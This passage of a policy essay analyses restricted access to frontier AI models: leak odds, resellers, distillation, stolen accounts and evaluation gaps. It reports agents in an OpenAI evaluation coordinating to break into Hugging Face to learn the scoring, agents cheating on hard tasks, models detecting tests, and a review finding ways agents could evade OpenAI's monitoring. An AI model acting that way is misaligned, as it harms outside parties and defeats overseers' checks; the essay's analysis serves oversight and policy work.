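With a 1% chance for each of 50 partners, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 200 partners it is about 87%. Project Glasswing grew from roughly the first number to the second between April and June 2026. Nobody knows the true value of p, and the result depends strongly on it:

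| Partners | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of any leak among 200 partners below 10%, each partner's chance of leaking would have to be below about 1 in 1,900. That is a demanding standard for an organisation where hundreds of people may use the model. The same formula works for individuals. If 5,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is again about 39%.

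The Mythos Preview case suggests that counting only partners makes n too low. The access came through a company working for Anthropic, so n should also include contractors and anyone else whose systems can reach the model.

#### Why the risks aren't independent

Partners often rely on the same cloud service, contractor or security software, so one break-in could expose many of them. In an extreme case, all 200 get access through a single supplier that has a 1% chance of a break-in, and leaks can't happen any other way. The chance of any leak is 1%, compared with 87% if each partner has an independent 1% risk, but a break-in exposes all 200 partners at once. The average number of partners that leak is two in both cases. Shared suppliers therefore make leaks rarer but larger, which is worse if one large leak would be a disaster.

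A leak at one partner can also raise the risk at others, because attackers will try the same trick on them and publicity about the leak can show attackers where to look. The risk can instead fall if the developer learns from the first leak and fixes the same weakness everywhere.

Some partners are also more likely to leak than others, even if their risks are independent. Suppose 190 of the 200 have a 0.5% chance of leaking and the other ten have a 10.5% chance. The average is still 1%, and the chance of at least one leak is still about 87%. But those ten account for more than half of the expected leaks, and leaving them out reduces the chance of at least one leak to about 61%. Checking the security of the weakest applicants can therefore achieve more than making every partner slightly safer, though some of those applicants may be hospitals or water companies that badly need the help.

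#### What output-only access changes

Under an output-only arrangement, such as Claude Security, the customer gets a report on its code and can't instruct the model directly. If 180 of the 200 partners had this kind of access, only 20 could leak direct use of the model. The chance of at least one such leak would fall from 87% to 18%, assuming a 1% chance for each partner with direct access.

The other 180 could still leak their reports. If each had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that something would leak during the year would still be 87%. But most leaks would reveal flaws in one customer's software, and would lose their value once that customer fixed the flaws. The developer would also have to protect the service that runs the model for all 180, since a break-in there would be another shared failure.

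### Leaked weights and leaked accounts

A developer can end a leak of access, sometimes very quickly. OpenAI ended the Sora leak in three hours, and Anthropic cut off SK Telecom as soon as the White House asked. A source told Nolan that in June Anthropic had only 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model, and it then switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco, kept access to the older Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access. Meta had no comparable way to withdraw LLaMA.

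But a developer has to know about a leak before it can end it. The artists announced theirs, while the Mythos group kept quiet and had access for at least two weeks. In that time, a malicious group could have used the model to collect software flaws, which it would still have known about after its account was closed. By 21 April, Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. The seven-day limit on access keys in Anthropic's current rules would help against a stolen key, but not against an insider who supplies a new one each week.

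An example with invented numbers illustrates how much more uncontrolled use can follow from leaked weights than from a leaked account. If ten people use a leaked account for 14 days, that is 140 person-days of uncontrolled use. If 1,000 people run a leaked copy of the weights for a year, that is 365,000 person-days, or about 2,600 times as much. The leak of the weights would have to be about 2,600 times less likely for the expected uncontrolled use to be equal, and this counts only the first year.

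Leaked weights become less important as other models catch up. After Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download in July 2023, few people had a reason to seek out the leaked original Llama. But if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked on the first day, defenders could have lost the entire head start of six to 12 months that Anthropic hoped to give them.

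## What do people who are shut out do instead?

People shut out by AI developers often buy access from an unofficial reseller, use an account that isn't theirs or download a less capable model. An official route can draw them back only if they qualify for it and prefer it to what they use now, which depends partly on their motives.

Most of the unofficial access researchers have measured is to models the public can already use. People who use it mainly want to avoid a price or a national ban, and there is little sign that many of them want the capabilities developers reserve for approved users. Programmes that lift safeguards for vetted security staff could therefore replace only a small part of this unofficial access.

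### Curious people and free riders

The group that got into Mythos Preview said they were curious. Most people who just want to experiment choose something easier. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that take the free allowance in an AI product and make it available to other software. One project uses the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle to power coding tools. Of the 62 AI services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 forbid at least one of these practices.

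The researchers conclude that this is growing rapidly, because 93% of the projects dated from 2026. That may overstate the growth. Projects that stop working tend to disappear, so a search late in 2026 would find mostly new ones anyway.

These users already have an official route, the free allowance, but they want more of it. Only a free and unlimited service would satisfy them all. They aren't a major safety concern, because they mostly get the ordinary public product.

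### Users in excluded countries

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but the many developers there who want it can buy access from resellers called transfer stations. These resellers advertise openly and forward customers' requests through accounts registered abroad. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists among the customers. Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants sell access to American models.

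*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 of these relay servers from eight days of scanning data, and later more than 80,000. The second figure comes from a longer search, so it doesn't show that the market grew. In one cluster, over 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, or about 13 addresses per relay. If that ratio held for all 80,000 relays, about a million addresses would be using them. This is a very rough guess, because the cluster may be unusual and an address can be used by one person or a whole office.

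Resold access can cost as little as a tenth of the official price. Qian explains that sellers exploit free credits and discounts, and split one subscription among several customers. Some also appear to use stolen credit cards. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarises an investigation in which some sellers did the same. Qian cites several Chinese developers who say the real profit comes from collecting customers' conversations, which can serve as training data. Nobody has verified how common this is.

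If the developers whom Qian cites are right, resellers can charge so little partly because they also profit from their customers' code and questions. The low price also makes the safety-valve claim harder to support. If Anthropic opened its service in China at its normal price, companies that care about reliability and secrecy might well switch, but students would have to pay up to ten times as much, and many would stay with their resellers.

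*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that people in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account if they disguise their location, while Anthropic more often bans accounts it suspects of being Chinese. Alongside the bans, a thriving underground trade in Claude access has developed. This is consistent with bans pushing users to resellers, though Claude's popularity with programmers would have created demand for resellers anyway. The ChatGPT users are also breaking the rules, so OpenAI's lighter enforcement may change how people bypass restrictions more than how much they do it. A developer can at least see what a single disguised user does over time, whereas requests sent through a reseller's relay arrive mixed with other people's.

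The model's safeguards still work on requests sent through a relay, but the developer can no longer tell who is asking, spot someone spreading a harmful project over many accounts, or permanently block that person. In June, Anthropic responded to an order to exclude foreigners with a worldwide shutdown because it couldn't verify nationality at scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

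Stricter identity checks have created business for people who defeat them. Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass such checks for somebody else, and warns that criminals can reuse the recruits' faces and documents for fraud. Anthropic's Defense Access relies on similar checks for individuals, so impostors could use the same trade to get official access.

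Small organisations inside supported countries are harder to trace. A hospital or a two-person security firm that can't get Mythos can still use Fable, and it may do without whatever Fable lacks. Nobody seems to have counted how many look for another way to get Mythos.

### Researchers who use resellers

Some published research has used AI models through unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined papers from two 2024 AI conferences and found 92 projects whose code called a commercial model. Of these, 21 sent requests to an unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched for the same resellers in other public code and identified 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Of those papers, 116 had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where access to some of the models is restricted.

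The researchers then tested eight models from each of three services with a fingerprinting method, which identifies a model from its characteristic answers. Eleven of the 24 failed. When the researchers tried the method on models they had set up themselves, it failed a correctly labelled one about 3% of the time, so such errors would explain perhaps one of the 11 failures.

Some customers seem to have received a cheap substitute. Others got a newer model than they had ordered, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of 2.0 Flash, which would still ruin a study of the older model. All three services passed the fingerprint check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the resold model's poor score on a medical test is not clear evidence of a swap. Something else may have caused the low score, but the answers would still have misled a doctor or researcher who relied on them.

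Resellers can also distort safety research. The team tried to trick models into answering harmful requests and scored how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 1. Under one attack, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90, while the resold versions scored about 0.67. Anyone studying only the resold versions would have thought Google's model was safer than it was. In another test, a resold GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 and the official one 0.02, so the resold version made the model look less safe than it was.

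A newer audit suggests the problem has continued. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten cheap relays gave noticeably different answers from the official model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the link with price is suggestive. The sample was not random and left out services without an English interface, which excludes much of the Chinese market.

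They also retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, and seven changed from passing to failing or the reverse. A researcher who checks a reseller only once, before starting a study, therefore can't assume that it will supply the same thing throughout.

Researchers are probably the easiest group to move to an official route. They need to know which model they are using, and few want to publish results that nobody can repeat. But free credits don't help a researcher in a country where the developer offers no service. Until that changes, journals could at least have authors disclose how they accessed the model, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

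### Competitors who copy a model

Some companies want a model's answers so they can train their own models on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* later gave a figure of 151 million queries for Alibaba.

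In September, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Anthropic separately blamed seven Chinese laboratories for campaigns against Claude. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that these disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

Anthropic accepts that distillation is widely used and legitimate, and says leading laboratories use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to competitors breaking its terms of use by copying Claude through false accounts.

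Distillation is also hard to tell from ordinary use. Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent traffic straight to Anthropic and uploaded 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Markovic reports that this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but the researchers couldn't read the messages. The pattern would also fit ordinary coding assistants, which send long files and get back short changes.

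Qian thinks American officials have mistaken a broad consumer market for a tool of a few laboratories. Qian and the officials may both be partly right, because resellers could be serving hobbyists and selling the records to laboratories. In that case, giving hobbyists official access would also reduce the supply of training data. The laboratories would not qualify for any existing programme, and a developer could meet their demand only by selling them the right to copy its model.

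### Criminals

Criminals often run models on accounts they have stolen from companies, a practice called LLMjacking. In some of the break-ins that Google's security staff investigated, the victim's bill rose by more than $100,000 in a day (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *The Rise of LLMJacking*, 2026). Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that one reseller charged its customers about $60 a month for unlimited use and left a single victim with almost $1 million in costs. These are some of the cases Google was called in to handle, so they show how bad a theft can get but are weak evidence of how common it is.

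Some criminals specialise in breaking in and others in reselling the access. Google expects this resale market to last, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026).

Hijacking exposed AI models appeals to hackers because somebody else pays, the hackers stay anonymous, and the developer has no account of theirs to ban, as the security company Symantec explains in Markovic (2026), *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. An official route would remove all three advantages, and it would turn these people down if its vetting worked.

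Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) found that some attackers wanted free personal use, while others sold access to people banned by a developer or living in sanctioned countries. A legal alternative might attract some of these buyers, but it would have to compete with illegal access at $60 a month.

Verification programmes could also make account theft more rewarding, since an approved account with fewer safeguards is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one. Companies can limit the damage by capping spending and restricting which models each access key can use, as Google recommends.

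### Downloadable models and the value of delay

Anyone who wants to avoid monitoring can download a model and run it privately. The model's developer permits this, so it isn't strictly bypass, but it still counts as uncontrolled use because nobody can see what the user does.

The Stimson Center argues that American restrictions may push other countries towards Chinese models. Those models are improving. Dagher (2026) writes in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that one of them, Kimi K3, had "pulled within reach" of the American frontier by the summer of 2026. When users switch to a downloadable model, the American developer can no longer see what they do, and they may not come back if the restriction ends.

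Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* says that restricting Mythos "only buys time", but that the head start is valuable to defenders. It adds that other kinds of risk may need a different response.

Restrictions that delay misuse can be worthwhile even if some people keep bypassing them. Suppose 100 people want to use a model for attacks, and an equally capable downloadable one will appear in eight months. If restrictions keep 70 of them out until then, that prevents 560 person-months of malicious use (70 × 8), even though the other 30 get access immediately. Distillation reduces this benefit if it makes the downloadable model available sooner. If that model appeared after three months, the same restrictions would prevent only 210 person-months.

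The choice between the two arguments should depend on how much worse the downloadable model is at the harmful task. If it is nearly as good, restricting the better model prevents little harm and drives users to a model where they can't be monitored. If it is much worse, an attacker who switches to it can do less damage, which justifies losing the ability to monitor some harmless users. General test scores are a poor guide to this gap, because a model can be close to the frontier overall and still be well behind at breaking into computers.

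The argument that restrictions drive people away is much stronger against national bans than against verification programmes. If Anthropic refuses a security tester access to Mythos, the tester can still use Fable, with monitoring. A developer in China has no official account to fall back on.

### Did opening an official route reduce bypass?

No one appears to have published a comparison of bypass before and after an official route to an AI model opened. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release and announced its return 18 days later, but three days is too short to establish what was normal. Resellers also depend on the official service, so they lost Fable too when Anthropic switched it off. Uren points out that the controls probably did stop distillation of the two models, but only by stopping nearly everyone from using them.

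The 18-day suspension could still show where people go when a model disappears, if somebody measured the use of relays and downloadable models during it. Uren bet in early July that resellers were already working to offer Fable, which is plausible, but he presents no sales figures.

The expansion of Anthropic's verification programme on 6 October is a better test, because it gave new users access to a capability while the ordinary service stayed available. Resellers were still advertising in late November, and Google was still warning about stolen accounts. The programme therefore didn't end bypass, but we can't tell from this whether bypass would have been higher without the programme.

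Anthropic and OpenAI hold most of the data that would settle the question. They could check whether the applicants they approved had previously used a relay or lost an account for breaking the rules. Team Cymru has given the affected developers the relay addresses it found. Anthropic could count how many requests from those addresses its cybersecurity safeguards blocked before and after 6 October, and compare the change with the change in ordinary requests from the same addresses. If blocked requests fell by 30% and ordinary ones by 10%, the programme might explain the difference.

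Relays change addresses and Anthropic adjusts its safeguards, so even this comparison would need careful interpretation. Cloud companies hold the corresponding records for stolen accounts. Resellers know best how many customers have left them but have little reason to publish the number.

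## Does early access weaken the evaluation of models?

In drug trials, early access did the most harm when it left researchers without patients or a comparison group. Early access to AI models doesn't cause that problem, because any number of companies can use a model while an evaluator tests it. It can still weaken evaluation if evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill, if developers test in private and publish only their best scores, if customers' praise replaces tests, or if the legal duties that apply to a full release don't apply to a limited one.

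### Too little time and too little access

Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and such a short period can leave them with nothing to report. In January 2026 Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, less than two weeks before releasing the model on 5 February. According to the system card, the safety document published with the model, Opus 4.6 often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. A model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so Apollo thought it could learn little without designing new experiments. These would have taken a long time, and Apollo gave no formal assessment.

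METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report, dated 11 February, on whether the same model might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. Like Apollo, it worried about tests that the model could recognise, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Some of the evidence that the model was safe therefore came from its release, which is reasonable when judging a model already on sale but can't help a developer decide whether to release one.

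Charnock and colleagues point out that when evaluators test only the public version, its safeguards can also hide what the model can do, and request limits may leave too few answers for a reliable estimate. Evaluators who can't rerun a test may also overestimate a danger, so more time and access can correct mistakes in both directions. The researchers think questioning the model alone may be enough for a minor update. For a large jump in capabilities, they suggest also giving evaluators a limited view of its inner workings, such as its word probabilities.

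An evaluator with good access may later lose it. Adan and colleagues say independent evaluation requires the freedom to reach and publish conclusions without undue influence, the means to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to assess models over time. METR has much of that freedom at Anthropic but can't be sure of the means or the continuity, because it can't repeat a test on an internal model if the company withdraws access. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it were held to accountants' independence rules.

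Redactions make it harder for others to check the evaluator's reasoning, which matters most when experts disagree about what the evidence means. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

None of these cases shows that a promise to early customers cut an evaluator's time short. Competition between developers could produce the same haste.

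### Private tests and public scores

A developer can make a model look better by testing many versions in private and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns these votes into ratings. It also let some developers enter unreleased versions under code names and withdraw them without publishing a score. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

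Testing many versions raises the best score even if they are all equally good. Suppose 27 versions have the same true rating, and chance variation in the votes gives their measured ratings a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest measured rating will be about 20 points too high on average, because the largest of 27 draws from a bell curve lies about two standard deviations above the mean. To check this in practice, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart.

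In one simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests. Much of that gain presumably comes from real differences between versions, since chance alone would rarely produce so much. A developer that releases the winning version has therefore chosen a better model by the voters' standards, but voters may like a friendly, confident answer that is no more accurate.

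Meta's case was worse because the company publicised the score of a version it did not release. An "experimental" Llama 4 model, which Meta had tuned for conversation, ranked second with a rating of 1417. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

Developers who took part in the Arena also received data on what its visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. In one experiment, when the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

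Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. The site's operators disputed the simulation and some of the figures. They kept private testing, arguing that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. But they tightened their rules after Meta's entry and said they would change how the site chooses which models to show. The researchers had asked them to limit the number of private versions and publish every score, which would have addressed the problem more directly.

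A published score is much more informative if evaluators know which version it belongs to and can test that version again. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend giving outsiders lasting access to the same model, partly so that developers can't report only their best runs.

### Praise from chosen customers

Companies with early access to a model often produce impressive results. Project Glasswing's partners found thousands of software flaws using Mythos, which is good evidence of what it can do for a skilled security team but very little evidence of how often it misbehaves or how easily a hostile user could get past its safeguards. Vetting is meant to keep hostile users out of the programme, so the safeguards get little serious testing there.

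A few dozen satisfied partners can miss a rare problem as easily as an evaluator can. If a model does something seriously harmful once in 20,000 sessions, and 50 partners run 100 sessions each, there is about a 78% chance that none of them will see it.

The developer also has some control over what the public hears. The artists who leaked Sora complained that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. A company that has received free credits and wants early access to the next model also has reason to soften its public criticism.

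There is little evidence, however, that developers have used praise in place of tests. They usually publish both. METR was right to give some weight to weeks of trouble-free use of Opus 4.6, because the users were the general public, including people who would have been glad to expose a failure. Trouble-free use by a few chosen partners can't provide the same reassurance.

### What the law counts as a release

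If legal duties began only when the general public got the model, developers could also avoid scrutiny by keeping a release small. Three laws deal with this differently.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The largest developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

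The number of users makes no difference under that definition. Giving Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations to secure their own software seems to count as deployment, while giving it to METR for testing does not. A developer could still abuse the exception by describing a customer trial as an evaluation. It is also unclear whether a developer has to report again when it lifts safeguards for approved users, since the underlying model may be the same.

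New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 defined deployment more broadly, so that a developer's own use of a model could also count, with exceptions for training, developing and evaluating models. But the governor negotiated amendments that replaced much of the bill with language modelled on California's law.

Under the European Union's AI Act, many duties begin when a developer places a model on the EU market, which means first supplying it for distribution or use there as part of a commercial activity. The supply can be free, so giving credits to a few European companies would probably count. Research and testing before that point are generally exempt, except for testing in real-world conditions. A model that only American organisations can use would probably not be on the EU market. This matters less for Fable and Mythos, because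 they are the same model and Fable is on general sale.

Developers therefore can't avoid these laws through a limited release to outside customers as easily as one might fear. The larger gap is in the rules for models that only the developer's staff use. The EU Act's preamble says that its duties for models should not apply to some purely internal uses. California requires the largest developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, but the public doesn't automatically see them.

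Developers also write some of the rules they follow. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic had created a weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when the technology changes every few months, but an internal model can already do damage outside the company.

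### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. An unreleased OpenAI model was mainly responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers events from 26 June to 13 July. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, which lasted several days. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

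Poor isolation harmed an outside company and also undermined the evaluation. If agents can find out how the scoring works, a high score may show only that they have learned to satisfy the scorer. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a summary of METR's spring report on four developers, reports that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. An evaluation that doesn't check for cheating would count those as real successes.

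Communication between agents also makes the results much less precise than they look. Repeated runs are useful because each one provides separate evidence. If n runs influence each other, so that the results of any two have a correlation of ρ, they are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 1,200 runs and a correlation of just 0.1, that is 1,200 divided by 120.9, or about ten. The correlation here is invented, but even a modest amount of sharing can make a huge test equivalent to a tiny one.

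OpenAI first planned to give METR's investigators two days on its premises. Because gaps in the data had weakened earlier drafts, it invited them back twice to look at more data and run more experiments, for a total of six days. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but the quality of the findings depended on its willingness to offer them.

Models also reached outsiders during the UK institute's tests that July, and in four earlier incidents during tests that a partner built for Anthropic. The partner's faulty setup, which Anthropic describes, makes the bad behaviour harder to interpret, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and may have believed their targets were not real. According to the complaint that Mowshowitz relays, Anthropic wrote to Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from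 that position. Better isolation would protect outsiders, and clearer tests would reduce such disputes.

### What evaluators found with deeper access

Shortly after the Hugging Face incident, two outside researchers were examining the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one person to OpenAI for three weeks. They could read the company's code and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff and published a shorter account.

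The monitoring system uses an AI model to review what the agents do and flag suspicious behaviour for people to check. The evaluators estimated that it was set up to cover between 75% and 94% of the agents' work with OpenAI's strongest models (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). At first it did not cover reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards. The evaluators also found several ways in which an agent could in principle avoid or defeat the monitoring. Testing through an ordinary account would not have uncovered these problems, because customers do not see the monitoring system.

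OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The review probably helped, but some changes were already under way when it began, and OpenAI's staff had spotted at least one gap themselves. OpenAI also told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked this when they published their findings in October.

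METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report are worth comparing because METR had much more access for one than for the other. The review with less access, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

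They broadly agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

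For the second review, which covered the risk that AI could speed up AI research dangerously, Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is a more specific challenge than saying that the evidence is inadequate. The reviews covered different risks, so access may not explain the whole difference, but it is hard to judge from a company's own summary of the evidence whether it has crossed such a threshold.

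Outside review can also change what a developer publishes. While METR was reviewing the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, Anthropic gave it a revised version, and METR expected the public version to follow it. In May, METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to change the public version of its February risk report. These revisions came too late to affect the original release decisions, but they could improve the evidence behind later ones.

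Evaluators who test many models can also notice trends that a single developer might miss. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on pre-release tests and finds that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. AISI published it in December, when some developers were still extending their monitoring. If models become harder to monitor, a company can watch all of its agents' work and still catch less misbehaviour than before.

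### Access for use and access for testing

Almost all the evidence that access strengthens evaluation comes from people whose job was to look for problems in the model. Security teams in Glasswing or Daybreak have a different job, so although they may find a fault in the model by accident, they have little reason to spend a week trying to reproduce it. A commercial partner also may not want to publish it.

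Security teams and evaluators also need different kinds of access. A security team needs a reliable model with just enough safeguards lifted for its work. An evaluator may need all the safeguards off, the model's unedited reasoning, a version that doesn't change during the test, and records of the developer's own use of the model. Adding another 100 companies to a trusted-access programme doesn't give evaluators any of these things.

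A limited release could still help testing, because outside evaluators can examine the model for months while vetted companies use it and before the general public gets it. The danger is that the developer treats the companies' experience as a sufficient test, or bases its release decision on their growing dependence on the model. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published terms let evaluators report bad findings, subject to redactions, but don't let them delay a release.

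## Which lessons carry over from drugs to AI, and what design do they suggest?

The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, a power that outside evaluators of AI models lack. Whether a lesson from drugs applies to AI depends on differences like this.

### Testing the comparison

A patient who takes an unapproved drug bears most of the risk and has agreed to it, while the victims of a misused model have not agreed to any risk. In Health-ISAC's *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber*, the security chief of the healthcare threat-sharing group worries about fast, coordinated outages that affect patients across a large area. Therefore, Delaney's plea to let patients decide what risks to take has little force for AI, and the case for vetting users is stronger. The closest drug comparison is thalidomide, which the FDA controlled tightly because it could harm an unborn child. But refusing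 access can also hurt third parties, such as the patients of a hospital that can't get a tool that would have found a flaw. This supports vetting users carefully, but not refusing them whenever there is doubt.

The next difference is that model weights, unlike drugs, can be copied. People on bootleg ddC needed a new supply every month, so somebody had to keep making it, but leaked weights can serve any number of people indefinitely. This badly weakens the safety-valve claim for any route that hands out weights. Kembery and Reed advise particular caution wherever a developer could not revoke access. The claim still holds for models that stay on the developer's servers. In one respect, these are easier to control than a drug, because the developer can watch how people use them, while a pharmacist can't see what happens to a pill at home.

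An independent regulator also decides whether a drug can be sold. The US government gets early access to some AI models but cannot block their launch, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). This makes the concern that early access erodes testing more worrying for AI. If early access slows a drug trial, the company still has to finish the trial before it can sell the drug. An AI developer can treat a few months of early use without apparent problems as the test, and it will not have missed any requirement.

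Early access to a drug also ends when the drug is approved. A withheld model may never be fully released to the public, and Fable users still can't get it to write exploits. Early access to AI can therefore become a permanent privilege, which strengthens the complaint about power.

Drug trials take years, but competitors may match a withheld AI model within months. If defenders get a 26-week head start, a two-week wait for approval uses up about 8% of it, and a 30-day government review about a sixth. Decisions must therefore be quick if early access is to help defenders. The case for keeping restrictions in place for years is weak, because they protect little once anyone can download an equally capable model.

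The maker's power to refuse access carries over almost unchanged. The FDA can't make a company supply a drug, and permission from the US government doesn't oblige Anthropic to accept a customer. Drug companies often refuse because they lack supplies, while AI developers mostly fear misuse, but they can face shortages too. In spring 2026 Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the White House objected on security grounds. Officials also reportedly feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the new companies without hindering the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

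### The routes side by side

| Route | Who authorises | Who can refuse | What must be reported | What protects testing | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded access | FDA and an ethics board | Doctor, manufacturer, FDA, ethics board | Serious unexpected harms promptly; yearly reports | FDA must find that access won't interfere with trials | End of treatment, approval, or a decision by the company or FDA to stop |
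| Right to try | No official; a doctor certifies the patient | Doctor, manufacturer | Serious harms, once a year | Patient must be unable to join a trial | End of treatment, or when the drug no longer qualifies |
| Trusted-access programmes | Developer, sometimes with the US government | Developer, sometimes the government | Suspected unauthorised use, to the developer (OpenAI) | No specific rule | When the developer withdraws it; usually no fixed date |
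| Researcher credits | Developer or another sponsor | Sponsor, sometimes the researcher's university | Often nothing; seven of ten programmes publish no measure of use or results | Little at stake, since the models are usually public | When the credits run out; six of ten programmes state no duration |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Developer or evaluator | Findings, subject to redactions | Right to publish, but no power to delay release | After a set term, or when the developer ends the arrangement |

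### Who should decide

The developer usually decides who gets access to AI. For the most dangerous permissions, such as writing exploits, someone else should have to agree too. The best evidence for this comes from the FDA, whose quick reviews sometimes improve a patient's treatment plan. Borysowski and Górski set eight conditions for the ethical use of an unapproved drug, including review by a party independent of both the manufacturer and the treating doctor. This doesn't show that AI developers now approve the wrong people, and outsiders don't have the records to check whether they do.

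The US government is an awkward choice for this job because it also wants to use the models itself. The National Security Agency was using the latest Mythos model when the June order cut off its access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). An office that needs a model for its own work may have reason to stop others from using it.

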